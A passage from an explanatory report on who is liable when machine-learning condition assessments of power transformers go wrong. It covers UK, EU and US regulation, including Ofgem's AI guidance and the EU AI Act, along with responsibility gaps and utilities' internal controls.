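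The prudence test gives utilities a reason to keep records of how they use a model. A utility that can't say which decisions its model changed, as PG&E could not in 2021, would struggle to show why it replaced one piece of equipment and left another, even if the choice was sensible. The test also covers unnecessary spending. If the invented company replaced all 54 of its flagged transformers without inspecting them, a regulator could reasonably refuse to let it charge customers for most of the cost.

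### The engineer

An engineer who makes a careless assessment at work seldom pays for the damage personally. In Britain and the United States, an employer is generally liable for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their jobs, and claimants prefer to sue the employer because it has more money. But the engineer can still lose their job or professional licence. British safety law also requires employees to take reasonable care of others, and prosecutors can charge those who don't.

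Professional rules in the United States hold engineers responsible for the work they approve, whatever tools produced it. The National Society of Professional Engineers applied this principle to AI in its ethics opinion *Case 24-02*. In the case, a fictional engineer used one AI program to draft a report about a contaminant and another to help prepare design drawings. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the drawings, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them.

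The society's ethics board objected to the hurried review of the drawings, because a licensed engineer must stay in "responsible charge", which means directing the work and checking it closely enough to take responsibility for it. It also criticised the engineer for entering the client's confidential information into a public program without permission. It did not object to the use of AI as such, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about it if the contract didn't require it.

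The opinion is harder to apply to condition assessment. A reviewer can compare a drawing's dimensions with the site, but can't check a 7.4% chance of failure by looking at the transformer. An engineer who approves the figure can check that the input data are correct, that the model was trained on similar equipment and that nothing known about the transformer contradicts the result. Responsible charge probably can't require more than that, because nobody could recalculate the output of a large neural network by hand.

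Many American utility engineers also don't need a licence, because states often exempt people who work for an industrial company or utility. Massachusetts removed its exemption for gas utilities after the 2018 Merrimack Valley explosions, which didn't involve machine learning. The gas company's work plan had failed to account for pressure sensors on a main the company was taking out of use. Having an engineer sign the plan might have led to a better review, but only if the engineer had known about the sensors.

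### The software supplier

A utility that wants to recover its losses from a software supplier has to start with the contract. Suppliers usually exclude indirect losses and cap the rest, often at about a year's fees. If the invented company pays £150,000 a year for its model and the contract has such a cap, the supplier would pay at most 1.5% of a £10 million loss. English law doesn't let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Courts can also strike out unreasonable limits in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to when both sides are large businesses with lawyers.

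Even without a cap, the utility might have no claim. A supplier that promises to catch 80% of failures has kept its promise if it misses one in five. Suppose the model misses three of the five failures in one year. A model that catches 80% of failures would do at least that badly about 6% of the time by chance, so one such year suggests that the supplier broke its promise but is far from proving it. A utility would find it easier to prove a specific error by the supplier, such as mixing up units of measurement or releasing an update without testing it.

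Ofgem advises companies to allocate the risks of AI along the supply chain and make legal liability clear in their contracts. This is sensible, but a supplier with £2 million in assets can't pay for a £10 million fire, whatever the contract requires. Insurance may help, but a high liability cap would probably raise the supplier's price. Utilities may benefit more from requiring suppliers to keep old versions of the model, disclose known faults and hand over data after a failure, since these duties cost less and help the utility find out what went wrong.

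### The inspection contractor and the Smokehouse Creek fire

A contractor that inspects equipment is in a similar position to a software supplier. The most prominent recent dispute of this kind arose from the Smokehouse Creek fire in the Texas Panhandle, which began on 26 February 2024, burned more than a million acres and killed at least two people. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives traced the fire to a decayed wooden pole that broke. A subsidiary of the utility Xcel Energy owned the pole.

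Xcel acknowledged that its equipment appeared to have been involved in starting the fire but denied negligence. A homeowner sued within days, alleging that the pole snapped at its base after the defendants failed to inspect, maintain and replace it properly. Litigation over the fire has also named a contractor that inspected poles for Xcel. In 2024 Xcel estimated its losses from the fire at $215 million or more. Machine learning is not reported as a factor.

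How a court would divide the blame depends on what the inspector recorded. If the inspector passed a pole that a competent person would have condemned, the contractor may have been negligent. If the inspector reported the decay, the court would look at how urgent the inspector made it sound and how long Xcel took to respond. If the inspector correctly recommended replacement within the period the utility's policy allows, and the pole broke before then, the fault may lie in the policy itself.

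The same questions would arise if software had assessed photographs of the pole. If it gave a score of 0.8 with no agreed deadline, the utility and the supplier could later dispute what the supplier meant by it.

### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software as a product. Only individuals can claim for their losses. The directive also excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes:

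| Loss after a transformer fire | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A resident's burns | Yes |
| A resident's house | Yes |
| A laptop that the resident uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| The utility's transformer | No, because its use is exclusively professional |
| An airport's cancelled flights | No, because the airport is a company and its loss is financial |

A utility therefore can't use the directive to recover the cost of a transformer that its software wrongly rated as healthy. But a resident could sue the software's manufacturer. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the resident by relying on a cap in its contract with the utility or by showing that the utility was also at fault, though it may be able to recover a share from the utility afterwards.

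The resident still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult, provided the resident shows that the defect or link is likely. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody can reasonably expect a model to predict every failure, so one missed failure would not necessarily make a model defective.

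The directive is less clear about an inspection company that runs a model itself and sends the utility a report. The directive excludes information as such. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the older directive, the EU's top court held that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An inspection company could argue that its report is also only advice. The argument is weaker for a supplier whose software the utility runs, because the directive explicitly covers software.

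The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An airport or factory that loses money because of a bad assessment therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which differs between countries.

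Neither directive applies in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products. That Act was not written with software in mind, and the Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025.

### The responsibility gap

Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question from who is legally liable. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create cases where nobody deserves it. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then causes harm, it seems unfair to blame either of them.

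The argument is weaker for condition assessment than for a machine that acts on its own. The invented company can't predict which failures its model will miss, but it knows the model misses about one in five. Its managers chose to use the model and decided what to do about transformers without alarms. It is fair to hold them responsible for those choices, just as it is fair to hold factory managers responsible for a known rate of accidents even though they can't predict who will be hurt.

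*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duty to explain a decision. A utility can accept blame and pay compensation without being able to explain why its model gave a healthy rating to a transformer that later burned. The public, and anyone trying to prevent another fire, would still need that explanation. Explanation tools may help, but knowing which inputs mattered most doesn't necessarily reveal why the model was wrong.

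Such gaps existed before machine learning. At North Hyde, many people each had a small part in the missed warning, and NESO blamed none of them by name. Using a model adds data scientists and a supplier to that group, which makes it more important to decide beforehand who must act on a warning.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that a person may get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the system and the company that built it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused on the operators' and pilots' mistakes.

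A later case fits her description fairly well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had neglected the job, but Uber had designed it so that one person had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which research on automation suggests people do badly.

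Utilities could create similar jobs by accident. An engineer who has to approve scores for 500 transformers in a 40-hour week has less than five minutes for each. The company could later cite the engineer's approval as proof of human oversight, although the engineer had no time to look for a missing bushing test.

A good reply to Elish is that the person sometimes really is in control. An asset engineer may have weeks to consider one transformer and the authority to order an inspection. Blaming that engineer for ignoring clear evidence would be fair. Removing the engineer's responsibility could also make decisions worse, since people in the flight-simulator studies relied less blindly on automation when they were accountable for their accuracy. The disagreement is mostly about whether a particular engineer had a real chance to reach a different answer. A company can check this by measuring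 how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the model.

### Four cases

The invented company's figures show how the legal position changes with what the company knew. The table assumes that inspections prevent failures and that the contract with the supplier promises the model's usual accuracy:

| Case | Chance of failure, as known beforehand | Utility | Engineer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
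| Nobody acts on an alarm, and the transformer fails | 7.4% | Probably liable: a £50,000 inspection would have avoided an expected loss of £740,000 | Exposed only if the alarm reached them | Unlikely to be liable |
| The model gives no alarm, the company relies on this, and the transformer fails | 0.1% | Good defence, unless other evidence showed a fault | Good defence on the same condition | Unlikely to be liable for one miss |
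| An engineer overrides a correct alarm | 1.7% if the engineer only found nothing wrong; about 0.5% if a known repair seemed to explain the gas | Weak defence in the first situation, much better in the second | Depends on the recorded reason | Unlikely to be liable |
| The company obeys a false alarm | 7.4% | Inspecting was reasonable; replacing for £3 million without inspecting was not | May have to justify the recommendation | Liable only if it broke a promise about false alarms |

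In the second case, the expected loss from leaving the transformer alone was about £11,000, less than the cost of an inspection. A court applying Hand's formula should therefore not find the company negligent just because the transformer failed. North Hyde would have been different even if a model had given SGT3 a good score, because the company also had the 2018 moisture result.

An engineer who overrides the model leaves a name and a written reason on record, while one who follows it may leave neither. An engineer who fears blame therefore has an incentive to agree with the model even when there is good evidence against it. The utility can reduce this incentive by asking for reasons in both cases and judging engineers on what they knew at the time.

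The fourth case, a needless replacement, rarely reaches court because nobody is hurt. Customers may pay slightly higher bills for a transformer the company didn't need, but few will find out. Companies therefore suffer far more from lawsuits over missed failures than over needless replacements, which only the regulator is likely to challenge.

### Rulings so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on who is liable for a wrong machine-learning assessment of power equipment. The closest decisions come from other fields, such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was worth less than C$1,000 and doesn't bind other courts, but it supports Ofgem's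 position that a company answers for the AI it uses.

A ruling on power equipment could take years. Utilities often settle claims after fires, and Ofgem closed the Harker case by agreement, so neither claims nor regulatory cases necessarily produce a detailed judgement about what a careful company should do. A decision on North Hyde may clarify how quickly a licensee must act on a test result that indicates danger, but it is unlikely to establish how far a licensee may rely on a model, because the warning there came from a laboratory.

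## What regulators and governments ask for or propose

There are no rulings to follow, so a company that wants to know what officials expect of its models has to rely on guidance, consultations and laws written mainly for other uses of AI. Britain has published the most about AI in electricity networks. Its regulator advises companies at length on governing AI but leaves them to decide how accurate a model must be and how much weight an asset manager should give it.

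### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem published its first guidance on AI in May 2025 and a second edition on 13 May 2026. The recommendations, which Ofgem describes as good practice, supplement network companies' existing licence conditions and add no new ones. A company can therefore depart from the guidance without automatically breaking a rule, though it should expect to explain why if something goes wrong.

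Ofgem's chief executive wrote in the foreword to the first edition of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) that the regulator had "not ruled out going further". A year later, Ofgem still thinks its existing rules are adequate for AI but may change its approach as the technology develops. The second edition mostly adds advice on transparency and on explaining a model's output.

Ofgem avoids detailed rules because they would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. Energy UK, a trade association for energy companies, had earlier objected to prescriptive wording. The speed of change is a good argument against rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one against rules on what to do with the result. For example, a rule requiring companies to respond within a month to any reading that indicates an imminent fault would apply equally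 to a laboratory report and a neural network, and new software would not make it out of date.

Ofgem's guidance makes organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use. It expects board members to keep ultimate oversight even when they delegate the work, and suggests they see regular reports on how well the AI performs and what staff have learned from using it. It also recommends that companies record the basis of AI decisions and give users a way to escalate an output that looks wrong. Such records are most useful if they include what engineers would have done without the model. PG&E did not formally record this in 2021.

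### Time to failure, black boxes and human oversight

Ofgem lists predicting when equipment will fail as one use of AI in forecasting. It suggests combining AI with established methods, comparing several models, and working out beforehand what could go wrong and how much it would matter. Duke Energy's hybrid of engineering rules and machine learning fits this advice well. A second model helps much less if it uses the same gas data as the first.

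The guidance contrasts AI, which nobody can fully test or explain, with conventional software, which may be fully testable and explainable. For an asset manager, that difference matters less than knowing what a condition score leaves out, whether the score comes from a spreadsheet or a neural network. Engineers could explain exactly how National Grid reached SGT3's end-of-life score of 12.7, but the score gave no warning about the bushing.

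A black box is a system whose users can't tell how it produces its output. Ofgem accepts that companies can use one successfully if they make up for the added uncertainty, for example by testing it and checking its output against reliable data or expert opinion. The company must then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. Ofgem also warns that a black box may malfunction without appearing to. If a gas sensor sticks at a low reading, for instance, the model may give a faulty transformer the same score as a sound one.

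Ofgem's guidance recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and asks companies to consider both overconfidence in AI and a lack of trust in it. This is sensible because experiments have found both errors, sometimes in the same people. Ofgem also warns that using AI may cause staff to lose skills they no longer practise and companies to report too many positive outcomes. For example, a utility overstates its results if it counts every repair after an alarm as a prevented failure.

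Models can also lose accuracy as equipment, sensors or operating conditions change after training. Ofgem suggests watching for this model drift by comparing the AI with an independent model or a conventional system. For transformers, this comparison can reveal a change long before enough have failed to measure accuracy directly.

### Asset records that software fills in

Ofgem also runs the AI Reg Lab, in which a company presents a real or hypothetical use of AI to a panel of technical and regulatory experts. Ofgem publishes anonymised findings, which are the participants' views and not Ofgem policy. Taking part does not give a company permission to use its system.

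Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a February 2026 session on a pilot project that could affect many later condition assessments. An energy company and its partner wanted to use generative AI to sort old asset records, fill in missing information and arrange the equipment in a hierarchy. Some of the new entries could be synthetic data, which software generates to stand in for real measurements. The company hoped better records would eventually support predictive maintenance.

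Participants saw synthetic data as a major opportunity and a major risk. In a hypothetical case, a company has 300 bushings but moisture results for only 200, of which 6 are wet. If software fills each of the 100 gaps with the most likely value, it will record 100 dry bushings. But if the untested bushings are wet at the same rate as the tested ones, about 3 of them are wet. A model that later uses these entries as test results will treat all 3 as sound, and an engineer who checks the records will see no missing tests.

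The participants mainly proposed keeping authoritative data clearly distinguishable from what the AI had inferred. They also wanted engineers to see the confidence level for each entry, what the system had changed and why. In the example, a record that read "no test; 3% chance of moisture" would still prompt someone to take a sample and would help investigators trace the error if a bushing failed.

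Participants also noted that experienced staff know things that are not in the records. Some of that knowledge will be lost when they retire, so a company that plans to rebuild its records with AI would benefit from having those staff check a sample of the new entries before they leave.

Yu reports that network companies see synthetic data as a way around shortages of real data, but that it needs clear standards for quality and validation. The British energy department has also sought evidence on the subject. Developers can use synthetic data to test whether software works, but not to learn how often real transformers fail.

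### Whether someone has to be able to explain a recommendation

In July 2026 the Reg Lab discussed decisions about large investments, which for a network company could include replacing transformers. According to a further Ofgem summary, *AI Reg Lab* (2026), the participants agreed that AI could help compare options and make decisions faster and more consistent, while people remained accountable for the result. They also thought a company should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it.

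This is stricter than Ofgem's guidance, which allows black-box models if the company controls the risk. There is a good case for the stricter view, because a manager who can't say why the software chose one transformer over another can't easily spot that it used an outdated test result, and will struggle to justify the cost to a regulator. An explanation may also reveal that the model has learned something irrelevant, such as how often engineers took samples.

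But a recommendation can be wrong even if its explanation is plausible. In the experiments, some explanations helped people reject wrong advice and others didn't. A model that has been right about many failures on other companies' transformers may deserve more trust than one that gives convincing explanations but has a poor record.

A company can often avoid the problem by collecting independent evidence. Suppose the invented company inspects all 54 of its flagged transformers. At the inspection accuracy assumed earlier, it condemns on average 3.6 failing transformers and 0.5 healthy ones, so a condemned transformer has about an 88% chance of failing. That justifies a £3 million replacement even if nobody can explain the original alarm, because the evidence now comes largely from what engineers found inside the tank.

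Unexplained good scores are harder to deal with because the company usually saves money by not inspecting a transformer that a black box rates as healthy, so it gets no independent evidence of the transformer's condition. Leaving an old transformer in place for another ten years may not look like a major investment decision, but it can have equally serious consequences. It would make sense to apply the participants' test to those decisions too.

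The other recommendations from July are less controversial. Participants wanted more validation and human oversight for large investments than for lower-risk uses. They also thought governance should cover how people review and approve the model's recommendations, as well as how the model performs. The North Hyde case supports this last point, because the laboratory's reading was clear and the failure was in what happened next.

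### The sandbox and the debate on assurance

Besides the Reg Lab, which is a discussion, Ofgem has proposed a technical sandbox, a controlled environment where companies could test AI systems before using them on a live network. It asked for views in July 2025 and later consulted on a 12-month pilot. Ofgem said in its May 2026 guidance that it planned to announce a decision in June, and in September the government still described the sandbox as under development.

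A sandbox would be better suited to testing how a model handles faulty or unfamiliar data than to measuring how many real failures it misses. Testers could feed the model records with missing readings, swapped oil samples or data from a transformer design that was not in its training data, and find out within days whether it flags the problem. To count missed failures, they would need old records from several companies, as in EPRI's comparisons.

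Ofgem then asked more broadly how a company can show others that its AI works. Its *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that ran from 17 June to 12 August, lists possible methods, including keeping documents and decision logs, stress tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and outside audits. Ofgem was exploring whether guidance would be useful and proposed no new requirements.

The document acknowledges that the industry has no shared understanding of how much evidence is enough. Ofgem also asked how rigorous assurance should be for safety-critical uses. For condition assessment, a sensible answer would depend on what the company stops doing because of the model. If the model only adds inspections to the existing timetable, a mistake mostly wastes money. If the company cancels routine inspections of transformers with good scores, it needs strong evidence that the model rarely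 misses a failure.

Ofgem also lists limited real-time monitoring of AI as a challenge, though this matters more for software that balances supply and demand minute by minute than for a model that assesses transformers.

Deciding who should check a model is also difficult. An outside auditor is more independent than the team that bought the model, but can only check the model against the criteria provided, as DNV did with National Grid's end-of-life scores.

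The electricity industry wants clearer expectations from Ofgem, but these tend to be more prescriptive. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) warns that without suitable assurance, companies may move too cautiously or use tools without adequate safeguards. Ofgem could make its expectations clearer without being too prescriptive by publishing examples of sufficient evidence for particular uses, such as ranking transformers for inspection, and letting companies provide equally good evidence instead.

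### The independent review

Lucy Yu's final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, appeared on 8 September 2026. Its recommendations fall under four headings: setting clear governance for increasing autonomy, operating and planning the system according to risk, ensuring consumers benefit from flexible demand, and introducing proven AI faster.

According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), a news agency report on the review, Yu recommends that continuing assessments of how likely and how harmful disruptions would be should guide grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036. She also proposes a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

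The proposal on risk would make condition assessments much more influential. Grid operators now rely heavily on fixed rules, such as keeping enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one large transformer or line. These rules don't distinguish between sound and suspect transformers, as an operator who used probabilities would. A transformer with a 7.4% chance of failing in a year has about a 0.15% chance of failing in a given week, compared with 0.01% for one with a 0.5% yearly chance. The operator might therefore refuse to take the suspect transformer's neighbour out of service that week, or pay a power station to reduce the load on the suspect one.

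This could save money and prevent blackouts, but it depends on well-calibrated probabilities. A ranking error in a maintenance plan may send an inspector to the wrong site, while the same error in a control room could lead the operator to run the network with too little reserve.

In her interim report in June, Yu described autonomy as letting software carry out certain grid operations within defined parameters and safety frameworks. She warned that autonomy without such frameworks creates new risks, and noted that these capabilities were neither mature nor common anywhere.

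The UK government's vision, published on the same day as the final review, considers an extreme case in which AI agents run most of the energy system. It raises the possibility that a person could be formally responsible for decisions they have no real chance to scrutinise, much as Elish described. It lists three safeguards to consider: introducing AI in stages, transferring responsibility to it gradually, and running the software alongside the existing process without letting it control anything (shadow operation).

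Shadow operation would work fairly well for condition assessment. The invented company could run its model for a year while engineers made decisions as before, then inspect the transformers on which the model and the engineers disagreed. It would learn a lot about false alarms but much less about missed failures.

The company could also transfer responsibility gradually. It might let the software order oil samples by itself, then inspections, while people still decided whether to condemn a transformer or declare it healthy. Duke already divides the work roughly this way. National Grid aims to have control systems reduce the load on equipment automatically, which goes further and would need stricter limits. If the invented company reduced load after every alarm, it would do so for 50 healthy transformers to protect 4 failing ones. That may be acceptable on a mild night with plenty of spare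 capacity, but not during a cold spell when the network needs every transformer.

None of Yu's recommendations is government policy yet. The government will respond mainly through a strategy on AI for clean energy, which may propose changes to funding, legislation or regulation. In June, Yu expected this strategy before the end of the year. By September, the energy minister, McCluskey, was promising it for "next year" (*Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*). British companies therefore have to work with the existing guidance until at least 2027.

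### Whether the EU AI Act covers condition assessment

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, imposes its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so whether a utility's model counts as high-risk depends mostly on what "safety component" means.

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a health index with weights chosen by engineers is probably outside the Act, but a neural network that produces the same score is covered.

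Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Read broadly, this could cover almost any assessment of a transformer, because a missed fault can start a fire. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describe safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Their examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

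On that reading, the answer depends on how directly the software protects anyone:

| Tool | Safety component? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that disconnects a transformer when it detects arcing | Very likely | It acts directly to prevent a fire |
| An alarm that tells control-room staff to switch a transformer off | Probably | It resembles the monitoring of water pressure |
| A ranking that decides which transformers get inspected | Uncertain | Engineers act in between, but a transformer ranked low may get no inspection |
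| A ten-year forecast of replacement costs | Probably not | Any effect on safety is remote |
| A program that turns old inspection notes into tables | Probably not | It supplies records and gives no protection itself |

Article 6 exempts a tool on the Annex III list from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, only does preparatory work for an assessment or improves work a person has already completed. A tool that materially influences decisions is unlikely to qualify. The supplier has to document why it believes the exemption applies.

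The ranking is again the hardest case. If a utility keeps its normal inspection timetable and uses the model to choose some extra inspections, the ranking is fairly easy to describe as preparatory, and the normal inspections can still catch a fault the model misses. But if the utility inspects only the 54 transformers with alarms, the ranking clearly influences the outcome, because it leaves the other 946 uninspected.

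The same software could therefore be classed as high-risk or not. Its classification under the Act depends first on the purpose the supplier intended, which gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as planning aids. A utility that changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. Before cancelling inspections because of a model's scores, a European utility should check what the supplier's instructions allow.

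Article 6 also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, but regulators are likely to follow them, so a supplier with a borderline product should compare it with those examples.

### What the Act would require

The high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Utilities and suppliers have another year to decide which of their tools count as high-risk, but a company signing a five-year contract now should decide before it signs.

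Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is usually the supplier. A utility that builds a model for its own use is also a provider. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documents, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For electricity systems, the provider can generally check its own compliance without an outside body.

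The provider also has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and explain how it measured that accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a provider could comply by giving an overall figure that is a poor measure of accuracy on rare failures.

The utility that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to override the output, and the provider must design the system so that they can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions. The experiment on doctors who had taken a course on AI suggests that awareness offers only modest protection.

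The Act requires utilities to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under their control. That is far too short for transformers. SGT3 caught fire six years and eight months after its dangerous moisture reading, and an investigator would want to see every assessment in between. A utility that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the Act and still be unable to explain why it had left a transformer in service.

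The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk AI decisions that affect them, such as those in recruitment, but it excludes critical infrastructure, including electricity. Residents near a burned substation, for example, could not use that right to find out why a model had rated the transformer as healthy.

### The United States

No federal reliability standard or state utility rule appears to specify how American companies should use machine learning to assess the condition of a transformer or circuit breaker. The general rules on maintenance and spending, including the prudence test, still apply.

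New York has audited utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, by the trade publication Utility Dive. California requires its large electricity companies to document their wildfire risk models, so outsiders can examine models like PG&E's. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, but it probably doesn't cover programs that only advise engineers.

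The most relevant federal advice, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), is voluntary. It gives utilities and grid operators a five-step method for adopting AI. A company first identifies what it needs, then chooses from a catalogue that sorts uses of AI by how serious an error would be, from "low" to "highest", and by whether the technology is ready. Later steps include assessing safety risks and adding engineering controls, according to the laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*. Engineering controls limit the damage if the AI is wrong. For example, a relay can disconnect a faulty transformer regardless of the score the model gave it.

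Sorting uses by consequence is a sound start, but the category should reflect the decision as well as the software. Using a dissolved-gas model to choose which transformers get an extra oil sample belongs near the bottom of the scale, but the same model belongs much higher if the company uses it to postpone maintenance on a transformer that supplies an airport.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed a different scale, based on how autonomous the software is. In its 2023 AI strategy, software at the lowest level gives people information for their decisions, and software at the highest level acts without human intervention. Most condition assessments belong at the lowest level, so this scale is less useful for them than one based on consequences, because a person who relies on a wrong score can still leave a dangerous transformer in service.

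The American standard PRC-005 shows what a binding rule on condition evidence might look like, though it does not involve machine learning. In it, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the main grid, sets maximum intervals for maintaining protective relays and related equipment. A company can lengthen the interval for a group of at least 60 similar components if maintenance records show problems in no more than 4% of them. The company has to keep checking the results, and batteries must stay on the fixed timetable.

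A similar rule could let a utility inspect transformers less often once a model had proved reliable, and require the utility to return to the old timetable if problems increased. The rule would have to count the faults that engineers find during inspections, as PRC-005 does, as well as failures. Few companies own 60 large transformers of the same design, so most would need to pool their records to use it.

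## Controls inside the utility

Regulators leave most of the detail to utilities, so each utility has to decide who checks a model's output and what happens next. Standards bodies, auditors and engineers have proposed many controls. All of them take staff time and some also need outages, so a utility should know which failure each control is meant to prevent.

### Who can make each decision

A dangerous reading can go unanswered when no particular person has to respond to it. The remedy is to name that person in advance. The invented company, with its 1,000 transformers, might divide the decisions like this:

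| Decision | Who can make it | Is the model's output enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Take an extra oil sample | Software | Yes |
| Inspect a transformer for £50,000 | One asset engineer | Yes |
| Switch a transformer off at once | The duty engineer, without asking anyone | Not usually |
| Cancel or postpone an inspection after an alarm | The asset manager, if two engineers agree | No |
| Replace a transformer for £3 million | The investment committee | No |

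Approval limits usually depend on how much a decision costs. Postponing an inspection costs nothing at first, so it may need no approval, even though it could lead to a £10 million failure. The table therefore gives the decision to postpone to someone more senior than the engineer who can order the inspection. Requiring senior approval slows decisions, so a committee that meets once a month needs an emergency procedure.

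ISO 55001, the international standard for asset management, has required a framework for maintenance and replacement decisions since 2024. Companies must define their criteria and choose suitable methods and tools, according to *ISO 55001:2024* (2024), a summary by ISO/TC 251, the committee responsible for the standard. According to NQA's *ISO 55001 Gap Guide*, the framework has to suit the organisation's type, size and complexity, so a company with 30 transformers doesn't need an investment committee. The standard's final draft, ISO's *Asset management* (2024), sets no technical requirements for particular types of equipment, so a company could comply while using a health score that leaves out bushings. Two related standards, IEC 63223 and 63224, adapt the ISO approach to electricity grids, according to ENTSO-E's *Asset management (processes, tools, and procedures)*.

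### Testing the model on the company's own fleet

A model that works well on one company's transformers may work badly on another's. A 2024 tutorial from the engineering association IEEE treats published scoring values as a starting point and advises users to check that the values suit their own transformers.

Recent work for CIGRE supports this advice. *Special Report for SC A2 Power Transformers and Reactors* (Rolles, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2026) summarises an Israeli paper that compared health indices with real failures. The sensitive indices detected failures early but raised more false alarms, while the less sensitive ones missed early deterioration. The paper recommends screening with an index, diagnosing the fault, and then having an expert check the result. Another paper examined gas data from 5,500 wind-farm transformers filled with a synthetic oil substitute and concluded that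 each fleet needs its own gas limits.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine learning in autonomous systems, is more demanding. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company starts with the accident it wants to prevent, such as a fire in a failing transformer that nobody switched off, and works out what the model has to do to prevent it. The company then gathers evidence on the training data, the model, its behaviour once installed and its test results, including those from a final test on data the developers never see.

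AMLAS requires a company to explain how a model's accuracy relates to the risk of an accident. A company that claimed a good gas score meant a low risk of fire would have to explain what protected it against a bushing failure. The drawback is that this argument needs a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one failure in five, a company needs a record of at least 14 failures, all of which the model caught. At the failure rate in CIGRE's newer survey, 1,000 transformers would take five years to produce that many. A company without that evidence can make the more modest argument that the model only adds inspections to a schedule that already keeps the risk acceptable.

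### Running the model before relying on it

A trial in which nobody acts on the model's output protects the company from a bad model, but if the model is good, the company may miss failures it could have prevented. If the invented company ignored every alarm for a year, it could lose £40 million to failures that £2.7 million of inspections would have prevented.

Inspecting the flagged transformers during the trial is a safe alternative. Even if the model picked 54 transformers at random, inspecting them would prevent 0.27 failures on average, saving £2.7 million, which is what the inspections cost. At the failure rate in CIGRE's newer survey, such a model would lose the company about £1.2 million. The company should therefore act on alarms from the start but ignore good scores, and keep every existing inspection until it knows how many failures the model misses.

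One year could be enough to answer the first question. If 4 of the 54 flagged transformers turned out to be failing, the true share would probably be between 2% and 18%. A share anywhere in that range would justify inspecting a flagged transformer, but not replacing it without an inspection.

CIGRE's *Digital twins for power transformers* describes five levels that a company could use to extend a model's role gradually. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a transformer that software updates with data from the real one. At the first level, the twin only displays the transformer's state. At later levels it detects faults, then forecasts failures, recommends actions and finally controls the equipment. A company could require new evidence before each step. About 60% of the organisations in CIGRE's survey of 70 experts had started digital-twin projects, but most of the projects were pilots or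 prototypes.

### Deadlines and escalation

A deadline prevents a warning from staying open indefinitely, and National Grid's repair orders did not have one. If nobody has acted by then, the case goes automatically to someone more senior, who can extend the deadline but must give a reason.

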